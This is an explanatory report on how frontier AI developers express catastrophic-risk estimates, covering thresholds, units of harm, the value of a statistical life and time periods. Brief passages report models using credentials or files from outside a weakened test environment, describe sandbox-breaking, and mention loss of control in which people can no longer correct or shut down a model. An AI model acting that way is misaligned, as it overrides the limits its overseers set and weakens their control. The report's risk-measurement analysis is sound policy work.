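# Units and Reporting Formats for Comparing Frontier AI Risk Estimates

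## What developers report now and why it cannot be compared

A risk estimate gives the likelihood and size of a described harm from a particular AI model, over a stated period and under stated conditions. The companies that build the most capable models publish a good deal about catastrophic risks, including someone using a model to make a biological weapon and a model acting against its developer's wishes. Little of this amounts to a risk estimate. Anthropic rates a risk "low", OpenAI announces that a model has reached a certain capability level, and Google DeepMind refers to additional harm "at severe scale". Readers mostly cannot tell from these documents which of two companies' models is more dangerous, or whether this year's version of a model is safer than last year's.

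### The parts of a risk estimate

The usual analysis of risk comes from nuclear engineering. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick proposed that a question about risk is really three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? An answer consists of a scenario $s$, a probability $p$ and a consequence $x$, and a full description of the risk is the whole list of such triples:

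$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}$$

For example, a criminal group might use a model to break into a hospital network and disable its equipment (the scenario), with a 2% chance of this happening within a year (the probability) and 20 deaths if it does (the consequence). If any one of the three is missing, the other two are of little use. A 2% chance of "serious harm" could mean 20 deaths or 20,000.

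Safety standards define risk in much the same way. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) builds on this definition rather than the one in the more general standard ISO 31000, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and so includes opportunities.

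Three other terms recur in the companies' documents. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards, such as the ability to guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the risk itself, such as a yearly chance of no more than one in a thousand of an event that kills 50 people. The model alone determines whether it has passed a capability threshold, but whether it has passed a risk threshold also depends on who wants to misuse it, how well their targets defend themselves and how well the developer's safeguards work.

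A safety framework is a company's policy setting out its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. In a risk report, the company applies that policy to particular models and judges the danger they pose. Companies also publish system cards, which describe a new model and its test results.

### What the main developers publish

Sixteen companies agreed to write safety frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The thresholds differ in kind as well as in level. Microsoft used qualitative descriptions to sort models into low, medium, high and critical, because it considered the science too young for anything firmer. Meta based its thresholds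 on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. xAI relied heavily on benchmark scores.

Anthropic's practice has changed most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's framework defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), has been in force since 8 July. It still contains capability thresholds, but the safeguards attached to them are now partly the company's own plans and partly recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The policy now relies much more on periodic risk reports, in which the company assesses "the overall level of risk", so how it expresses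 that level matters more than it did before.

Anthropic expresses its rating of misalignment risk in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The change from "very low" to "low" could represent either a doubling of the risk or a hundredfold increase.

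A rating of "low" can also hide an improvement. Help Net Security reported that in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. A rate of misbehaviour in a test is not a probability of catastrophe, and the two would not be expected to fall in proportion. But Anthropic's August assessment, which covered Mythos 5, also rated the risk "low", so a reader who has only the ratings would conclude that nothing had changed.

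That August assessment is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and its structure is close to that of a quantitative estimate. The part on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment, if it existed, is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Engineers who carry out a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) also break an accident into a chain of events, but they give each event a probability and multiply. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the mitigations fail is 0.4%. Another reader could just as correctly take the phrases to mean 5% and 55%, which gives 2.25%, more than five times as much.

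It can also be unclear what a rating applies to. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The risk of misuse could differ a great deal between the two, so a figure for "the model" would need a stated release condition, meaning how people can access it.

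OpenAI reports capability levels. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, a model that reaches "High" in a risk area needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal group that reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leaders. OpenAI added a framework for legal compliance in May 2026 but still describes the older document as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI 2026). In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This describes what the model can do, but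 not how many attacks would follow from a release or how much damage they would cause.

OpenAI has since begun to adopt safety cases, a practice from aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk and says the company aspires to produce them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, reports that the company has introduced them, along with required reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. A safety case can include a risk estimate but does not have to. A developer may argue that the risk is acceptable because the model is incapable of the harm, is unlikely to attempt it, or would be stopped by controls. Two companies could both call the risk acceptable with quite different amounts of risk in mind.

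### Thresholds stated in harm and in capability

Most of the frameworks use thresholds, so these are the natural place to look for comparability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies' thresholds. The table paraphrases its findings for cyberattacks and for the lower of the biological thresholds. "Uplift" is how much using a model increases a person's or group's ability to cause harm.

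| Developer and framework | Cyber threshold | Lower biological threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that causes additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: the model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
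| Anthropic, February 2026 (cyber) and April 2026 (biological) | None | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold concerns harm and OpenAI's concerns capability. Anthropic had earlier described the worrying cyber capabilities but said that the exact threshold was not yet clear, and in February 2026 it dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues think that Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's High level have roughly the same danger in view. Even so, they point out, a model can reach High without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Their own formula for expected harm explains why. For each type of attack,

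$$E[H] = N \times P \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the harm done by a successful one. A test of hacking ability is evidence mainly about $P$. If the developer admits only vetted customers, $N$ may stay small, and a model with a high $P$ may add little harm. To get from OpenAI's wording to Google DeepMind's, someone has to supply the other two factors, and neither company's threshold contains them.

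The biological thresholds look more alike because all three concern people of modest skill or resources, but the similarity is mostly in the wording. Each company measures added help or harm from its own baseline (for OpenAI, the tools available in 2021), and the decision that a model has reached a threshold depends on caution as well as evidence. Anthropic declared its threshold crossed for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a provisional, precautionary step. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the High level but treated the model as High. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. A reader cannot tell from these three announcements whether Gemini was less capable or Google DeepMind was less cautious.

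Even a single company's reports are hard to compare over time. Anthropic's upper biological threshold, which covers novel weapons, used to depend on whether a model could "significantly help" capable teams. In April 2026 the company conceded that, taken at face value, many models already met that description. The July version of the policy instead requires that a model could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic said in April that Claude Opus 4.7 fell short of the upper threshold and in September that Mythos 5.1 did too, but the threshold had changed in between.

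### Two models in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues illustrate the practical effect with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. Both had taken the same test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt. No model before 2026 had completed it. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both completed 22 steps on average.

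OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity. It introduced safeguards, started a trusted-access programme and published the results against criteria it had set in advance. Anthropic's Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no requirements under its policy. Anterola and colleagues argue that both companies would have had to act under a shared rule requiring stronger safeguards after any full completion of the test.

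Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the release of the successor model through the same programme. Anthropic's response was in one respect stricter than OpenAI's, but it was an ad hoc decision. An outsider could have predicted OpenAI's response from its published policy and checked afterwards whether the company had kept to it.

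Anterola and colleagues also write that Mythos Preview "substantially exceeds" GPT-5.5 on this test, but ten attempts per model seem too few to support that. They give the exact 95% interval for 2 successes in 10 as roughly 3% to 56%, and the same method gives about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Both models could clearly do something that no earlier model could, but the intervals overlap too widely to establish that one was three times as good as the other. Success rates also rise with the token budget, with no sign of levelling off, so even this shared measurement means little unless the budget is reported with it.

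### Risk tolerance in twelve frameworks

A company could make its capability thresholds comparable by stating how much risk they are meant to allow. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, looked for such statements as part of a wider assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without waiting for better science.

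Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the largest risk it is prepared to accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted to see a probability together with a severity, but they often found words like "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition behind them, in numbers or otherwise. They argue that this matters because a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot examine it. They add that without a fixed reference point, a company can relax its standards between versions of its framework and nobody can show that it has.

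The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not its quality or what the company does in practice. The criteria come from industries with decades of accident records, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Several frameworks have also changed since they were scored, Anthropic's more than once. But the finding on risk tolerance depends little on scoring details, and the 2026 documents described above do not suggest that developers have changed how they report. Their main results are still verbal ratings and capability levels.

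### What the EU's Code of Practice accepts

Regulation has not imposed a common format. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, requires signatories to estimate "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to such models. This covers two of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, and a separate measure covers the third by requiring scenarios.

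The Code leaves the form of the answer open. Signatories may express an estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, and it may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code gives three examples:

- a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a qualitative matrix, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high"
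- a quantitative matrix, which combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros

Each company also decides how many scenarios to include and how detailed to make them, as long as the number and detail are appropriate. Each company defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional.

One argument for this latitude is that methods are developing quickly, and a required number could push companies into inventing one. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. It also acknowledges that, with such latitude, one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

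A report that rates risk as "moderate" cannot be compared with one that gives percentages. Two reports can be just as hard to compare even if both follow the Code's most exact example. Imagine that company A reports a probability of 1–2% and damage of EUR 1–10 billion for AI-assisted cyberattacks, while company B reports 0.1–0.2% and the same damage. B's model looks ten times safer only if both figures cover the same period. If A's covers a year and B's a month, B's probability over a year is about 1.2–2.4%, slightly more than A's, assuming the chance is the same each month. The companies might also have considered different attacks, such as ransomware against hospitals for A and an attack on a power grid for B. Or A might have counted all AI-assisted attacks, and B only those that would not have happened without its model. It would then be unclear what comparing the figures would show. The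 Code's measure on risk estimation does not specify the period or which attacks to count, so both reports could comply with it.

### What has to be fixed first

Two figures mean the same thing only if the people who produced them made the same choices on each of the following:

- the unit of harm and, where the figure is a probability, the severity level (the number of deaths or amount of damage at which an event counts)
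- the period that the figure covers
- the model version, with its safeguards, its release condition and the amount of use it gets
- absolute risk (the total with the model in the world) or marginal risk (the difference the model makes), and in the second case the baseline for measuring that difference
- the scenario, described in the same words, including who acts, against what target and by what means
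- the method for getting from test results to an expected number of incidents
- the form of the result, which could be a single probability, an expected number of deaths or a curve that runs across many levels of severity
- the range around the figure, and how confident the developer is that the true value lies inside it
- the way of describing how strong the evidence is, and what to report when there is too little of it for any figure at all

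## Choosing deaths, money or both as the unit of harm

Anterola and colleagues measure the harm from biological attacks in deaths and from cyberattacks in money, which are natural units for a biological attack and for most cyberattacks. They consider it infeasible for now to model the harm from AI that automates AI research, which could make other dangers arrive sooner, so they measure the speed of AI progress instead. A company that followed their approach would have three results in three units and no way to add them up. Converting everything into one unit solves that problem but requires a judgement about what a life is worth. If two companies value a life differently, their figures will again mean different things.

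### Five candidate units

The simplest unit is expected fatalities, which is the number of deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, added up over all outcomes. A 2% yearly chance of an attack that kills 20 people comes to 0.4 expected deaths a year. Deaths are fairly easy to define and count, but this unit omits injuries, illness and financial losses. An epidemic that kills 50 people and puts 100,000 in hospital scores the same as a bomb that kills 50, and a wave of online fraud that ruins thousands of households scores close to zero.

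Counting each injury as a fraction of a death closes part of the gap. A US government table of road-crash costs, *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, calculates these fractions by dividing the full cost of an injury by the full cost of a death. On the standard injury scale, a level 3 (serious) injury counts as 0.08 of a death, a level 4 (severe) injury as 0.20 and a level 5 (critical) injury as 0.67. These weights are for road crashes, and an infection that permanently damages the lungs might need different ones.

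Public health researchers often count healthy years of life lost, which they call disability-adjusted life years. For each death they add the years the person would otherwise have lived, and for each illness or injury they add its duration multiplied by a weight for its severity. The death of a 20-year-old with 60 years left counts six times as much as the death of an 80-year-old with 10 years left. This unit suits diseases that mainly kill the old or the young. But a developer would have to assume the ages of the victims in an attack that has never happened, and two developers could easily assume different ages.

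Money can measure harm from theft, ransoms, repairs, lost business and medical bills. The scope of monetary estimates varies, even though they look precise. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage, about $500 billion a year, that includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. A ransom is a loss to the victim but a gain to the criminal, so an estimate of victims' losses would include it, while an estimate of the loss to society as a whole might not.

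A developer can also list harms separately, each in its own unit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the severity scale can refer to an event, such as a successful cyberattack or the acquisition of a biological weapon, instead of measuring damage. This helps most with loss of control, where the eventual harm is hardest to describe. If people could no longer correct a model or switch it off, but everyone was still alive, the death toll would be zero and the property damage might be too.

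| Unit | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fatalities | Captures the gravest harm, misses illness and economic disruption | Misses theft, fraud and most disruption | Captures deaths, misses a lasting loss of human authority |
| Deaths plus weighted injuries | Adds survivors, if the weights suit infections | Adds patients hurt when hospital systems fail | Adds injuries, with the same gap |
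| Healthy years lost | Reflects victims' ages and long illness, but needs assumptions about both | Adds little | Adds little |
| Money | Captures treatment and closures, and deaths only through a conversion rate | Captures the main harm, misses deaths unless converted | Has no obvious price for lost authority |
| Separate harms | Keeps deaths, illness and disruption apart | Can include power cuts and other failures of infrastructure | Can include escape or deception before any damage |

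### The value of a statistical life

To put deaths and money on one scale, governments use the value of a statistical life. This is the amount of money people trade for a small change in their own risk of dying, scaled up to one expected death. Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death per year in return for $1,420 more in pay. On average one of them will die as a result, and between them they receive $14.2 million. With $\Delta w$ for the extra pay and $\Delta p$ for the extra risk,

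$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\Delta w}{\Delta p} = \frac{\$1{,}420}{0.0001} = \$14.2 \text{ million}.$$

The result describes how people treat small risks, not the price at which anyone would agree to die or the amount a court would award a bereaved family.

Economists estimate this trade-off largely by comparing pay in more and less dangerous jobs, after adjusting for other differences between the jobs and the workers. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) also mentions purchases in which consumers may pay more for a safer product. The estimates vary widely. For several years, an office of the US Environmental Protection Agency used values from $1 million to $10 million in 2000 dollars, a range that EPA (2024) describes as consistent with two reviews of the wage studies.

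The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026. The department calculates this figure by adjusting its 2012 value of $9.1 million for changes in prices and real incomes. Other agencies also use the department's value. Houser and Sunstein (2024), in *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*, report that the Department of Homeland Security was using it in regulatory analyses when it was $12.5 million in 2022 dollars.

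Even within one government, people disagree about whose lives the number should cover. In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes an objection from W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University, who saw "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. An AI developer that picked its own value would take a side in disputes like this one, possibly without telling its readers.

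### What legal definitions imply

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, contains the best-known legal measure of catastrophic harm from AI. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
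- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

If the law's two thresholds, 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, describe equally serious events, a death is worth $20 million. That is about 1.4 times the Department of Transportation's figure, which equates $1 billion with roughly 70 deaths. The two values are surprisingly close, given that lawmakers chose the thresholds for their roundness.

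The $20 million is poor evidence of what California thinks a life is worth. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, gives the thresholds as more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, which implies $10 million per death. By the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the threshold for people had fallen to 50 while the dollar threshold was unchanged. The implied value of a life therefore doubled in two months, and the committee's summary of the amendments does not mention any debate about it.

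SB 53 further weakens the comparison by counting a serious injury the same as a death, and its definitions do not include "serious injury". Under the road-crash weights, 51 level-3 injuries are equivalent to about 4 deaths, yet they cross the same threshold as 51 deaths. For the money threshold, property can be intangible, but according to the September analysis a fall in share value does not count. An attack that cut a company's market value by $5 billion and did $100 million of other damage would therefore not qualify.

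Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave New York's threshold as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from September 2023, gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of catastrophe. Taken as 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, these examples imply $100 million per death, five times the SB 53 ratio. They are also 40 times SB 53's threshold for deaths and 200 times its threshold for damage. An attack that killed 500 people and destroyed $20 billion of property would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall well short of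 Anthropic's examples.

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticises Anthropic's numbers for lacking a clear justification. She warns that a company could argue for a higher death threshold to put its system in a lower risk class. She wants international working groups to set the thresholds and give their reasons. Still, a common severity level makes reports easier to compare, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. One advantage of fifty deaths is that two state laws already use it, although developers estimating the chance of a pandemic would also need much higher levels.

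### One incident or a year's total

A unit also needs a counting rule, because two correct comparisons in dollars can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose company A's model enables 200,000 extra frauds a year, each costing the victim $10,000, while company B's model creates a 1% yearly chance of one attack that does $5 billion of damage. A's model is 40 times worse by expected yearly loss, at $2 billion against $50 million. But the yearly chance of a single incident above $1 billion is zero for A's model and 1% for B's.

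This difference affects the illustrative cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues, in which about 73% of the yearly harm that AI adds comes from phishing, email fraud and other common attacks. They compare the total with SB 53's $1 billion legal threshold but warn that the threshold is only a reference point, since most of these attacks individually fall far below it.

The July version of SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which might have let a prosecutor add up a gang's frauds over several months. The enacted version covers only harm from a single incident.

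The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that would make developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of fault, takes the opposite approach. A developer reaches the bill's threshold if 100 or more deaths, or 500 or more substantial injuries or illnesses, arise from one event or from the combined operation of its models over twelve months. Property damage counts once it totals more than $1 billion over twelve months. If a company's chatbots contributed to 150 separate deaths in a year, it could reach this bill's threshold without coming near SB 53's.

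| Definition | People | Property damage | Counting rule | Implied value of a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | About $100 million |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident | $20 million |
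| Future of Life Institute model bill | 100 deaths or 500 injuries | More than $1 billion | One event or twelve months for people, twelve months for property | $10 million |

There are good reasons to measure both the harm from a single incident and the total harm over a year. A single huge incident can overwhelm hospitals or halt a payment system in a way that the same loss spread over a year would not. But a rule that covers only single incidents gives a developer no reason to report steady harm, however large the total. A report could include both figures, as long as it labels them and defines what counts as one incident. The definition matters because a computer worm that infects 100,000 companies over a weekend could count as one incident or 100,000.

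### How rare extremes take over an expected value

Yearly totals have another weakness when the worst outcomes are very large. A one-in-a-million chance per year of killing all eight billion people adds

$$10^{-6} \times 8 \times 10^{9} = 8{,}000$$

expected deaths a year. Suppose the same model also creates a 10% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 people. That adds 10 expected deaths, for a total of 8,010. If better safeguards then cut the chance of the smaller attack from 10% to 1%, the total falls to 8,001, and a reader would hardly notice a tenfold improvement. If the developer's experts change their minds about extinction and call it one in ten million, the total falls to about 800, although nothing about the model has changed.

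If every death counts equally and the probability is correct, the small chance of extinction is the larger part of the risk, and leaving it out because it is small would be arbitrary. But no test or accident record can show whether the probability of an event that has never happened is one in a million or one in ten million, so the headline figure depends mostly on the least certain number in the report. Two developers with similar models could publish totals that differ by a factor of ten because they consulted different experts.

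Exceedance probabilities, the chances of reaching stated severity levels within a period, avoid this problem. In the example, the yearly chance of at least 50 deaths is about 10% and the chance of at least a billion is one in a million, so revising one estimate barely affects the other. An F-N curve, which plots yearly frequency against number of deaths, extends this to the whole range of severities. If a developer publishes expected deaths, it should also state how many come from outcomes above a given size, such as a million deaths, so that readers can compare the remainder separately.

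### Pricing mass death

Valuing eight billion deaths at $14.2 million each gives about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's yearly economic output. That is more than anyone could pay, and no one would be alive to pay it if everyone died. This suggests that the value of a statistical life does not work for catastrophes.

The value of a statistical life can reasonably be applied to a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, because it is a rate for small risks and this is a small risk to each person. At $14.2 million per statistical life, removing the risk would be worth $14.20 a year to each person, or about $114 billion a year for everyone. That amount is large but imaginable, and it equals 8,000 expected deaths at the usual rate. The method is harder to apply when the probability is high. At a 10% chance of extinction, each person would have to pay $1.42 million at the same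 rate, which is more than most people will ever own.

Using wage studies to put a price on deaths has two problems even when the probability is tiny. First, workers in these studies are pricing a risk to their own lives, with their families and everyone else expected to survive. Their choices reveal little about what they would pay to prevent the deaths of their children and the loss of all later generations, and that amount could be much higher. Second, the rate comes from one rich country. The US Department of Transportation raises its value as American incomes rise, and applying the same logic across countries would put a lower price on deaths in poorer ones. Kasirzadeh asks which ethical and economic principles should guide the valuation of life across regions, a question wage studies cannot settle. A single worldwide rate avoids unequal prices but no longer measures what people in each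 country would pay.

When harm comes later, developers also have to choose whether to discount it. Economists usually give future money less weight, because money invested today grows. At 3% a year, $1 billion of damage in 30 years counts as about $410 million now, and at 7% as about $130 million. People have long disagreed about whether to discount deaths too. If a safeguard's costs are discounted and the lives it saves are not, it can always look better to spend the money later. The argument against discounting deaths is that a death in 2056 seems no less bad for the person who dies than a death today. Discounting has little effect on a report covering a single year, unless the harm is slow to appear or the developer counts the lives of future generations. Publishing undiscounted deaths by year would let readers apply their own rate.

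### One figure or several

A single figure for harm can help a company decide whether a $50 million safeguard is worth buying, or help a regulator decide which of two models to examine first. Where one model is worse on deaths and the other is worse on money, neither decision can be made without some exchange rate between deaths and money. If no rate is stated, whoever makes the decision will still apply one, perhaps without realising it.

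But the rate can determine the answer. In the invented example below, model A adds 10 expected deaths and $3 billion of damage a year, and model B adds 110 deaths and $1 billion.

| Value of a death | Model A total | Model B total | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million (Department of Transportation) | $3.14 billion | $2.56 billion | A |
| $20 million (implied by SB 53) | $3.20 billion | $3.20 billion | Neither |
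| $100 million (implied by Anthropic's 2023 examples) | $4.00 billion | $12.00 billion | B |

A reader who saw only the totals could not tell whether the developers disagreed about their models or about the value of life. The same problem affects comparisons over time. The transport department's value rose from $13.7 million to $14.2 million in its latest yearly increase, so a developer using it could report a risk nearly 4% higher for a model that had not changed. A combined total also treats any harm without a price as zero, which is a serious omission for loss of control, and it hides who is harmed. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, a distinction that is lost when all deaths are added together.

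Some decisions don't need a single scale for deaths and money. SB 53 sets a separate threshold for each, and an event qualifies if it crosses either one. A company could set its own limits in the same way. Rankings and cost-benefit decisions do need a conversion between the two, but the developer need not choose it. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the same reasoning applies to setting a monetary value for a death.

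It is therefore better to publish expected deaths, injuries by severity and financial losses as separate figures, along with any harms that fit none of these categories. A developer that also wants a combined total can add one, stating the conversion rate, its source and the price year. Readers who prefer a value of $20 million per death to $14.2 million can then recalculate the total.

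## Fixing the time period, the model version and the amount of use

A developer that reports a 1% chance of an attack killing at least 50 people has specified the unit of harm and the severity level. The figure could still cover a month or a decade, one model or every model the company runs, and a thousand vetted customers or a billion members of the public. Arithmetic can make some of these figures comparable, but only under assumptions that often don't hold for AI models.

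### Annual exceedance probability

Flood engineers usually express risk over one year, as an annual exceedance probability, which is the chance that a river reaches or passes a given level at least once in a year. The US Geological Survey explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that a "100-year flood" has an annual exceedance probability of 1%. Two can come in successive years because the first does not prevent the second. For an AI model, the equivalent is the yearly chance of at least one incident that reaches a stated severity level, such as 50 deaths.

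If this chance $p$ is the same every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of getting through $t$ years without an incident is $(1-p)^t$. The chance of at least one incident is therefore

$$P_t = 1 - (1 - p)^t.$$

*Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, a table from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), shows that a flood with a 1% yearly chance has a 10% chance of happening at least once in 10 years and a 26% chance in 30. The same formula can convert a probability over several years into a yearly one. If a developer reports a 10% chance of an incident over ten years, the chance of no incident is 0.9. The tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895, so the yearly chance is about 1.05%. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close enough for most purposes, but division becomes less accurate as probabilities grow. A 60% chance over ten years is 8.8% a year, while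 division gives 6%.

For common harms, the probability of at least one incident is uninformative. A model that enables an average of five serious frauds a year and one that enables fifty both have an almost 100% chance of enabling at least one in a year, but their expected numbers of incidents differ tenfold.

### When the risk changes within months

Engineers can learn from decades of measurements of a river because its behaviour changes slowly, but AI changes much faster. The complexity of tasks that AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to a UN scientific panel (The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). At that pace, models a year from now would handle tasks three to eight times as complex as those today's models can handle.

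Experts expect new capabilities to change yearly risks too. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, a constant 0.3% comes to 3% and a constant 1.5% to 14%. If the capabilities arrived halfway through, the answer would be 8.7%. The calculation then needs a separate probability for each year,

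$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_t),$$

where each $p_i$ is the chance of an incident in year $i$ if none has happened before.

The risk can change even faster when safeguards fail or are repaired. Suppose a model creates a 0.02% chance of a serious attack each month. After three months, someone publishes a way round its safeguards, and the risk rises to 0.3% a month. Two months later the developer fixes the problem, and the risk returns to 0.02% a month. Over nine months the total is about 0.74%. A developer that had extrapolated from the first three months would have reported 0.18%.

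Many risk models cannot represent such changes. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe most current risk models as snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed set of defences. They doubt that a single attack chain can cover even a year of risk.

Developers can reasonably report a changing risk either as a separate probability for each year or as one probability for the expected life of the model version. Yearly probabilities show when developers expect the risk to rise, but they require guesses about future attackers and defences. Engineers use lifetime probabilities for structures. For example, Ventura County Public Works' *Frequently Asked Questions on Flood Statistics* (2007) calculates a 39.5% chance of at least one 100-year flood during the 50-year life of a flood control project.

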